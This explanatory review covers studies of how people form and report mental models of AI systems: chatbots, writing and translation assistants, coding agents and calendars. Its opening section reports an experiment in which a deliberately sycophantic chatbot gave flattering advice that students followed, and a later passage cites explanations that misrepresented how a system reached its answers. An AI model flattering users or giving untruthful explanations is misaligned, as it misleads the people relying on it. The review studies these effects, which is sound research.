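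Bo and colleagues used ratings and interviews to find out how students saw the chatbots. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and in the interviews only seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy. Yet students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. The ratings did reflect some of the difference, since students reported that the less sycophantic chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more.

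Some students noticed a difference but misunderstood its cause. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. This resembles the mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson documented, in which people overlook the real influence and name a plausible one. Another student gave the less sycophantic chatbot a low reliability rating because it said, correctly, that the program was overfitting, or learning its training data too closely. The rating reflected the student's mistaken model of the task, but a researcher could easily have taken it as evidence of the student's model of the chatbot.

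### Mental models created by a description

Rismani and colleagues tried to create mental models with their two videos about an AI writing assistant, rather than measure the ones people already had. They recruited people who knew little about such assistants, so that existing beliefs would interfere less with the videos' effect. The functional video lasted about four minutes and the structural one about nine.

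Before participants started writing, Rismani and colleagues asked them seven questions to check whether the videos had worked. Four were about using the assistant, and three were about its inner workings, such as whether it filters suggestions before showing them. People who had seen the structural video did better on those three. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the structural-video group would have the higher score about 75% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

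This is good evidence that people remembered the video, but weaker evidence that they had a structural model. The questions covered facts they had heard a few minutes earlier. Nobody had to use those facts to predict what the assistant would suggest after a particular sentence, which would have better tested whether they could run the model in their heads.

Another question shows that a quiz alone can suggest a serious misunderstanding that nobody seems to have. People had to say whether it was true or false that the assistant "does not rely on AI". Both videos were about an AI assistant, so the statement was false. Those who had seen the structural video did worse on this question, but in interviews after the task, everyone knew that the assistant used AI. Rismani and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the word "not".

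The structural video had no clear effect on how people controlled the assistant. Both groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, gave the assistant a similar number of instructions, and wrote a similar share of their letters themselves. People who saw the structural video tended to write more detailed instructions, but the difference was small.

The letters by people who had seen the structural video contained more errors, though. Rismani and colleagues counted the corrections per word suggested by Grammarly, a writing checker, and the groups differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 1.25). People who had seen the structural video also accepted more suggestions with planted errors, relative to the length of their letters.

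Rismani and colleagues had expected the opposite. In their pilot study with eight people, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted contained errors, compared with 11% in the structural group. The reversal is a reason for caution about either result. Another is that 67% of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. The researchers found no sign that native language explained who accepted flawed suggestions, but groups of 24 are too small to rule this out.

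The evidence that the structural group found the assistant easier to use is also fairly weak. The researchers set a stricter threshold because they were testing five ratings at once, and the difference did not reach it.

If the structural video did cause the extra errors, one reason may be that people learned from it that the assistant filters its suggestions before showing them, and took this to mean that it checks their quality. Knowing how a language model continues a sentence wouldn't have helped them spot a spelling mistake. A more complete mental model can be more accurate about most of a system and still make a mistake that matters for the task more likely.

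People's accounts of the errors also differed from their apparent behavior in the logs. Two of every five suggestions contained a planted error, and most people said they had noticed such errors. Some said they avoided these suggestions, and others said they corrected them. Nobody described leaving an error in, but some people appear to have done so. They may have been embarrassed to admit it, or they may have missed those errors and so been unable to report them.

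### Inferring a model of speech translation from choices

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on users' behavior. The 45 users listened to short passages in French and saw a machine translation of each sentence into English, along with a multiple-choice question about the passage. For each sentence, they could accept the machine's translation or replace it with a professional one. A separate program then tried to answer the question from the resulting English text, so users could not succeed through their own general knowledge.

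In 11 of the 16 passages, the machine translation contained an error that made the program answer wrongly. A correct answer earned 12 points if the user replaced no sentences, 9 if they replaced one of four, 6 if they replaced two, and nothing if they replaced all four. Users lost 6 points for a wrong answer. To do well, they therefore had to replace only the sentence with the critical error.

Han and colleagues divided the users into three groups of 15. One group received no help, another saw a transcript of the French, and the third saw the translation with the parts that probably contained errors highlighted. The table compares the groups' results with those of three strategies that require no knowledge of the system. The figures for these strategies were calculated by assuming that each passage has four sentences and at most one critical error.

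| | Questions answered correctly | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | | |
| No help | 65% | 47 |
| Transcript | 68% | 50 |
| Highlighted errors | 70% | 39 |
| **Strategies that need no knowledge** | | |
| Replace nothing | 31% | −6 |
| Replace two sentences at random | 66% | 30 |
| Replace everything | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy alone is almost useless here as a measure of users' mental models, because someone who replaced half the sentences at random would get about as many questions right as the real users did. The total scores are more informative because they also reflect whether users could tell which sentences to leave alone. The group with highlighted errors had the highest accuracy but the lowest score. Han and colleagues explain that these users often replaced whatever the system highlighted, which improved the answers but wasted points.

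Users with intermediate or fluent French came closer to the best possible score as they went through the passages, but those with basic French did not. Users with basic French tended to replace more sentences over time, apparently to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

At the end, the users also wrote about the errors they had learned to look for. The most common answer was unnatural, overly literal translation. For the group as a whole, these answers agreed with the users' choices, which improved most on passages where the translation was unnatural or incomplete, or where the speech was noisy or easy to mishear.

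The study's design makes this agreement less impressive. Han and colleagues chose passages with particular kinds of error, so users had little chance to notice any others. They also encouraged users to take notes on the same questions during the task, saying this would help them make better decisions. Like other kinds of guided reflection, taking notes may have influenced the behaviour that the notes later seemed to confirm. A stronger test would compare each user's notes with that user's choices. For example, it could check whether the people who wrote that the system gets names wrong were the ones who replaced sentences containing names.

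Users had the most trouble with errors related to a passage's topic. The system translated passages about science better than passages about sports, but few users seem to have used this difference, even though they knew that every passage would be about one or the other. Users can see an unnatural sentence on the screen, but they need several passages to notice that the system is weaker on sports. They may have become better at spotting bad translations without learning much about the system.

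### How cost, trust and language knowledge affect choices

A choice to replace a translation doesn't mean that the user thinks it is wrong. Suppose a passage has four sentences and the user suspects only one of them. If *p* is the chance that this sentence contains a critical error, accepting it brings an average of:

12 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 12 − 18*p* points

Replacing it brings a certain 9 points, so replacing is better whenever *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. A user who is 80% sure that the sentence is fine should therefore still replace it. If a replacement deducted 6 points instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 33%, and the same user should accept the sentence. A researcher who saw only the choices might attribute the difference to mental models, when only the deduction had changed. The threshold also varies between people because some dislike losing points more than others.

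Trust has a similar effect. Suppose Omar and Priya each see ten good translations and ten bad ones. Omar distrusts machines and replaces nine of the bad translations and eight of the good ones. Priya replaces six of the bad ones and one of the good ones. Omar catches more errors, but Priya is much better at telling good translations from bad. The total number of replacements mostly reflects how much someone trusts the system, so the difference between the replacement rates for bad and good translations is a better measure of what they know.

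In the sycophancy experiment, students relied on both chatbots to a similar extent but followed bad advice more often with the sycophantic one. Bo and colleagues would have found no difference between the chatbots if they had measured only how often students relied on them.

The way a system presents its answers can also change how often people accept them. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested a system that recognises activities in videos and explains its answers. People who saw explanations that didn't truthfully reflect how the system reached its answers agreed with it less and performed worse than people who saw no explanations. Nourani and colleagues assessed mental models with a separate prediction task, which avoids treating agreement with a system as a measure of understanding it.

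Han and colleagues' task also can't separate knowledge of French from knowledge of the system, because either can lead to the same correct choice. A fluent French speaker can recognize a wrong translation without knowing when the system tends to fail. Someone with basic French has to rely on odd-sounding English or on what they have learned about the system.

Their measure of fluency makes this worse. They started with users' self-rated French, then moved some users up or down a group depending on how closely their ratings of some translations matched an automatic quality score. The fluent group scored an average of 57 points, compared with about 40 for each of the other groups. But if people had to be good at spotting bad translations to count as fluent, it is partly circular to conclude that fluency leads to a better mental model.

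Researchers could separate these influences by asking for beliefs before choices. A user could hear a French sentence and estimate the chance that the system will mistranslate it, without seeing the translation. This would make it much harder to succeed just by comparing the two languages. Comparing the estimates with the choices would also show whether people act on their beliefs, given the costs. Han and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kelly and colleagues that asked for beliefs in a similar way. People predicted how accurate an AI agent would be over rounds of 12 trivia questions, and earned more for closer predictions.

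## Reviews of how mental models of AI are studied

The results of these experiments with AI systems are hard to compare because they are in different units and concern different systems. Two recent reviews suggest that this is typical of research on AI.

The broader review, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, covers 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy examined how each study defined and elicited mental models, and what type of mental model its method assumed. They then analysed how these varied with the type of AI system.

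Studies don't always measure mental models as they define them. Researchers might define a mental model as something a person can mentally simulate to predict what a system will do, but then only ask people to rate how well they understand the system. These ratings don't test whether people can make such predictions, and experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth suggest that people often rate their own understanding too highly.

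### One system or a class of systems

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that some studies elicit mental models to evaluate how well people understand a particular system, while others do so to find out what lay theories people hold about a whole class of systems.

In the first kind of study, a researcher could score Dana's beliefs about her own spam filter by comparing them with an engineer's account. In the second, the researcher might ask how email programs in general recognise junk. If Dana said that they learn what each person likes, she would be right about some filters and wrong about others. The researcher could report how many people share her belief, but could not score its accuracy because the question is not about a single system.

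Combining the two kinds of study can make methods appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose Dana says in an interview that spam filters learn from their users, but predicts that her own filter will keep marking her bank's emails as spam no matter how often she presses "not spam". She may think her filter is a bad one. To test whether the methods agree, a researcher would have to ask about the same filter with both methods.

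### Methods that follow the type of system

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the system's characteristics and the habits of their research community than on theory. This was particularly true in studies of predictive and explainable AI, and of autonomous vehicles and driver assistance.

The workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, which shares its first author with the review, cites examples of each family of methods. In one example, drivers sorted driver-assistance functions into categories. In another, people drew the environments they imagined around a voice assistant. The proposal mentions prediction tests alongside experiments on explainable AI.

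Research communities can have good practical reasons for keeping to one method. A prediction task is easy to score when a system gives one label per case, and much harder when it writes an essay. But if each community does this, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the system. For example, 36 of 40 studies of image classifiers might use prediction tasks and the other four interviews, while 40 studies of driver assistance have the opposite split. If people seemed to understand more in the studies with prediction tasks, the reason might be the method, or it might be that classifiers are easier to understand. Only the eight studies that used the less common method for their system would help to separate the two.

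The choice of method may also affect which types of mental model researchers find. In an interview or a drawing, Dana can compare her filter to a bouncer, but she can't do that in a multiple-choice quiz about thresholds. A research community that uses only quizzes could therefore conclude that people don't think in analogies.

The review ends with nine guidelines meant to get researchers to choose their methods more deliberately and to make their studies easier to compare. Its findings imply that researchers should at least state whether they are studying one system or a class of systems, what type of mental model they want to elicit, and why their method suits that type.

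### Studies of conversational agents

Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, reviewed 48 studies of chatbots and voice assistants published between 2000 and 2023. They searched three academic databases and followed up the references in the papers they found. They included only peer-reviewed studies that investigated mental models, and left out work on broader topics such as user experience.

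They too found that methods were inconsistent and that researchers had no standard way to evaluate a mental model. But the two reviews are not fully independent evidence of this, because a study of how people understand Alexa could be in both.

Sanchez and colleagues point out that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with other terms, such as "folk theory" and "sensemaking". If two teams asked people the same questions about what Alexa does with their recordings, a review might include only the study that called the answers mental models. A review that stops in 2023 probably covers scripted chatbots and earlier voice assistants more than the systems people use now, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

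Cena and Grasso found that an agent's communication style, embodiment (such as whether it has a face or body) and role all influence users' mental models. This also makes it harder to compare methods across studies. If one team interviews users of a cheerful chatbot with a name and a face, and another gives a card sort to users of a plain text box, the two groups may have different mental models even if the same software produces the answers.

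### What a review of practice can't show

Wide use of a method, such as interviews, does not show that it is valid. Researchers may prefer a method because it is cheap, suits the system, or is what reviewers expect. A standard method would make results easier to compare, but it could also lead all researchers to make the same error. The lack of a standard does not show that existing methods are bad, since different methods may elicit different knowledge.

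Counting the studies that used several methods would not show whether those methods agree, either. Sanchez and colleagues cite Anderson and colleagues' experiment with the strategy game as an example of structured judgement, the family of methods that includes prediction tests. The students also described the agent in their own words, so a review that gave each study a single label would miss the second method. A study can also use two methods, as this one did, without reporting how each person's results on them correlate.

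A review could combine such correlations if enough studies reported them. Estimating a correlation of 0.30 to within about 0.10 requires about 320 people, or seven studies the size of Han and colleagues'. The combined estimate would be hard to interpret unless the studies used similar methods on similar systems.

### A coding agent and a hidden password

Sometimes a single wrong belief matters more than a person's overall score. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits the files in a programmer's project and runs commands there. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore, and who may therefore accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. The .gitignore file tells Git, a program most programmers use to keep a history of their code and share it, which files to leave out, such as one that contains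 a database password. It doesn't by itself stop other programs from opening those files.

Suppose Priya, a programmer, holds this belief. The agent could still open her password file by name, or run her program and read the password in an error message. Her mistake is easy to make because the listed files never appear in the code she shares. Some search tools skip them too, so she may even have watched the agent search for the password file and fail to find it.

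Methods differ greatly in how likely they are to reveal what Priya thinks:

| Method | What the researcher might learn |
|---|---|
| Open interview | Probably nothing, because people seldom list the things a system doesn't do |
| Direct question about .gitignore | Her answer, but not whether she had ever thought about it before |
| Think-aloud | "That's ignored, so it's fine", if she happens to add a password file during the session |
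| Relatedness ratings | That she connects ".gitignore" with "agent", but not how |
| Concept map with both terms | A link such as ".gitignore hides files from agent" |
| Free card sort | That ".gitignore" and "password file" belong together, perhaps under "security" |
| Sort into "agent can read" and "agent can't read" | Which files she thinks are safe |
| Record of her behaviour | That she keeps a real password in the project folder |

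The behaviour is especially hard to interpret, because someone who knew the agent could read the password might still leave it in the folder if they trusted the company or had copied the setup from a tutorial. The think-aloud remark is also ambiguous, since "fine" might refer only to sharing the code.

A prediction task could identify the belief if the researcher chose the cases carefully. Suppose Priya has to say whether the agent could read each of four files. Her answers would depend on what she believes:

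| File | Believes .gitignore blocks the agent | Believes the agent can't read passwords | Believes the agent can read everything in the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, in .gitignore | No | No | Yes |
| Passwords, not in .gitignore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meeting notes, in .gitignore | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meeting notes, not in .gitignore | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each belief produces a different pattern of answers across the four files, although the first two beliefs produce the same answer for the first file. The researcher should collect these answers before showing Priya any replay of the agent.

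The wording of the question also matters. Priya might be asked whether the agent *could* read the password file or whether it *will* read it during the next task. Suppose the agent opens the file in one task out of ten. If Priya always predicts that it won't, she will be right 90% of the time, and an ordinary prediction task would suggest that she understands the agent well. Yet the chance that it opens the file at least once in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

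### Answers that vary

Much of what language models do is less definite than the fairly definite fact in the password example. In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer identifies three traits that make systems built on language models harder to understand: their output is uncertain, people interact with them in ordinary language, and their behaviour changes over time. Each trait also makes elicitation methods harder to compare.

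When similar requests produce different answers, even a perfect mental model doesn't allow perfect predictions. Suppose a chatbot asks a clarifying question in 70% of cases and answers straight away in the rest, with nothing to indicate which it will do. A user who knows this does best by always predicting a question, and will average 14 correct predictions out of 20, while someone who tosses a coin will average 10. Because both scores vary by chance, the coin-tosser will do at least as well as the informed user about one time in eight. A researcher could instead ask users how often the chatbot would ask a question in 100 similar cases, and compare their estimates with the results of many runs.

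Researchers may also have no complete account of the system, such as Norman's conceptual model, to compare with a user's model. Hoefer argues that writing one is very difficult or even impossible when part of the system is a language model, because its workings are complex and its training details are often secret. A score like "seven of the engineer's ten propositions" means less if the engineer can't fully explain the system either, but researchers can still check specific beliefs, such as whether an agent can open a file.

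### Products that change

A company can replace the language model behind a product without changing how the product looks. Suppose a researcher interviews Priya about a chatbot and gives her a prediction task a week later, but the company updates the chatbot in between. Her interview might be accurate and her predictions wrong even though her beliefs hadn't changed, and the researcher might conclude that the two methods disagree. The researcher could avoid this by using both methods in one session or by checking her predictions against answers saved from the earlier version, although the first method could still influence her answers to the second.

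Users' beliefs can also become outdated. Hoefer cites a report by Kate Moran of the Nielsen Norman Group, a user-research firm, on people who had learned early on that assistants such as Siri and Alexa could do little and didn't test the limits again after the assistants improved. An elicited model may therefore accurately describe an earlier version of the product, and a new user could score higher than someone who has used it for years.

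### Descriptions in human terms

Hoefer illustrates these difficulties with a study of TellTime, a calendar that uses a language model to turn a spoken account of someone's day into entries. Eighteen people tried a manual version, a voice-only version and one that combined the two. They thought aloud as they worked and were interviewed afterwards.

Some participants spoke in short, separate statements, such as "9 am ate breakfast", although the system could usually handle long stories told out of order. One said she was used to rushing because of Siri, and another had assumed from experience with Zoom's transcripts that they had to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less experience of technology treated the calendar more like a friend. Hoefer gives no counts for this comparison, and the participants were a convenience sample, so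 the difference may not hold more widely.

The short statements would have been hard to interpret from recordings of the commands alone. They could have reflected a belief that the system can't follow a story, or just a habit carried over from Siri. The interviews helped to explain them, though participants may not always know why they spoke as they did.

Other remarks plainly described a person-like system, as when one participant thought of the AI as "a friendly, helpful little guy in the computer". This could be a joke, a convenient figure of speech or a belief that affects what the participant expects. A researcher who codes interviews for anthropomorphism might count it in all three cases, while a quiz on the system's parts would miss it. Researchers could find out whether it is a belief by asking for predictions that depend on the comparison. A person would probably remember a conversation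 from yesterday and get annoyed by the tenth correction. If the participant expects neither from the calendar, the "little guy" is probably only a way of talking.

### Agents that act out of sight

A spam filter sorts email into two folders, where users can see its decisions. An agent may read files, use several applications and visit websites before it gives the user a short report. Sanchez and colleagues suggest that this makes mental models harder to form and to elicit. Users have less to observe, so their accounts may depend more on the agent's own report. Guided reflection on a task would start from an episode that the user mostly missed, so a replay would teach them more than usual.

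It is also harder to decide what system the user is supposed to understand. An agent's behaviour depends on its language model, its tools, the user's settings and its permissions on a particular computer. Suppose Omar has changed his settings to block his agent from opening his password file, and Priya has not. If both say that their agent can't open the file, Omar is right and Priya is wrong. Using the same answer key for both would misjudge one of them, so researchers have to score each person's accuracy against that person's own setup.

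### The workshop planned for 2027

The ACM Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, which will take place in Helsinki from 8 to 11 February 2027, has accepted the workshop that Sanchez and colleagues proposed. They plan a half-day meeting of 25 to 30 people. The questions for discussion include whether researchers can meaningfully compare elicited mental models within and across studies, which methods suit present AI systems, and how to study mental models that keep changing as people use a system.

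The participants will also try the methods in pairs. One person will choose a method and spend 40 minutes using it to elicit the other's mental model of either a coding agent or an image generator. Sanchez and colleagues limited the exercise to these two systems so that groups can compare their results, and intend to publish the material from participants who consent.

Each pair uses a different method and involves a different person, so the exercise can't show whether two methods agree about the same person. The participants will also know far more about mental models than most users do. The exercise could still provide a small test of convergence if a second elicitor used another method on the same person without having seen the first elicitor's results.
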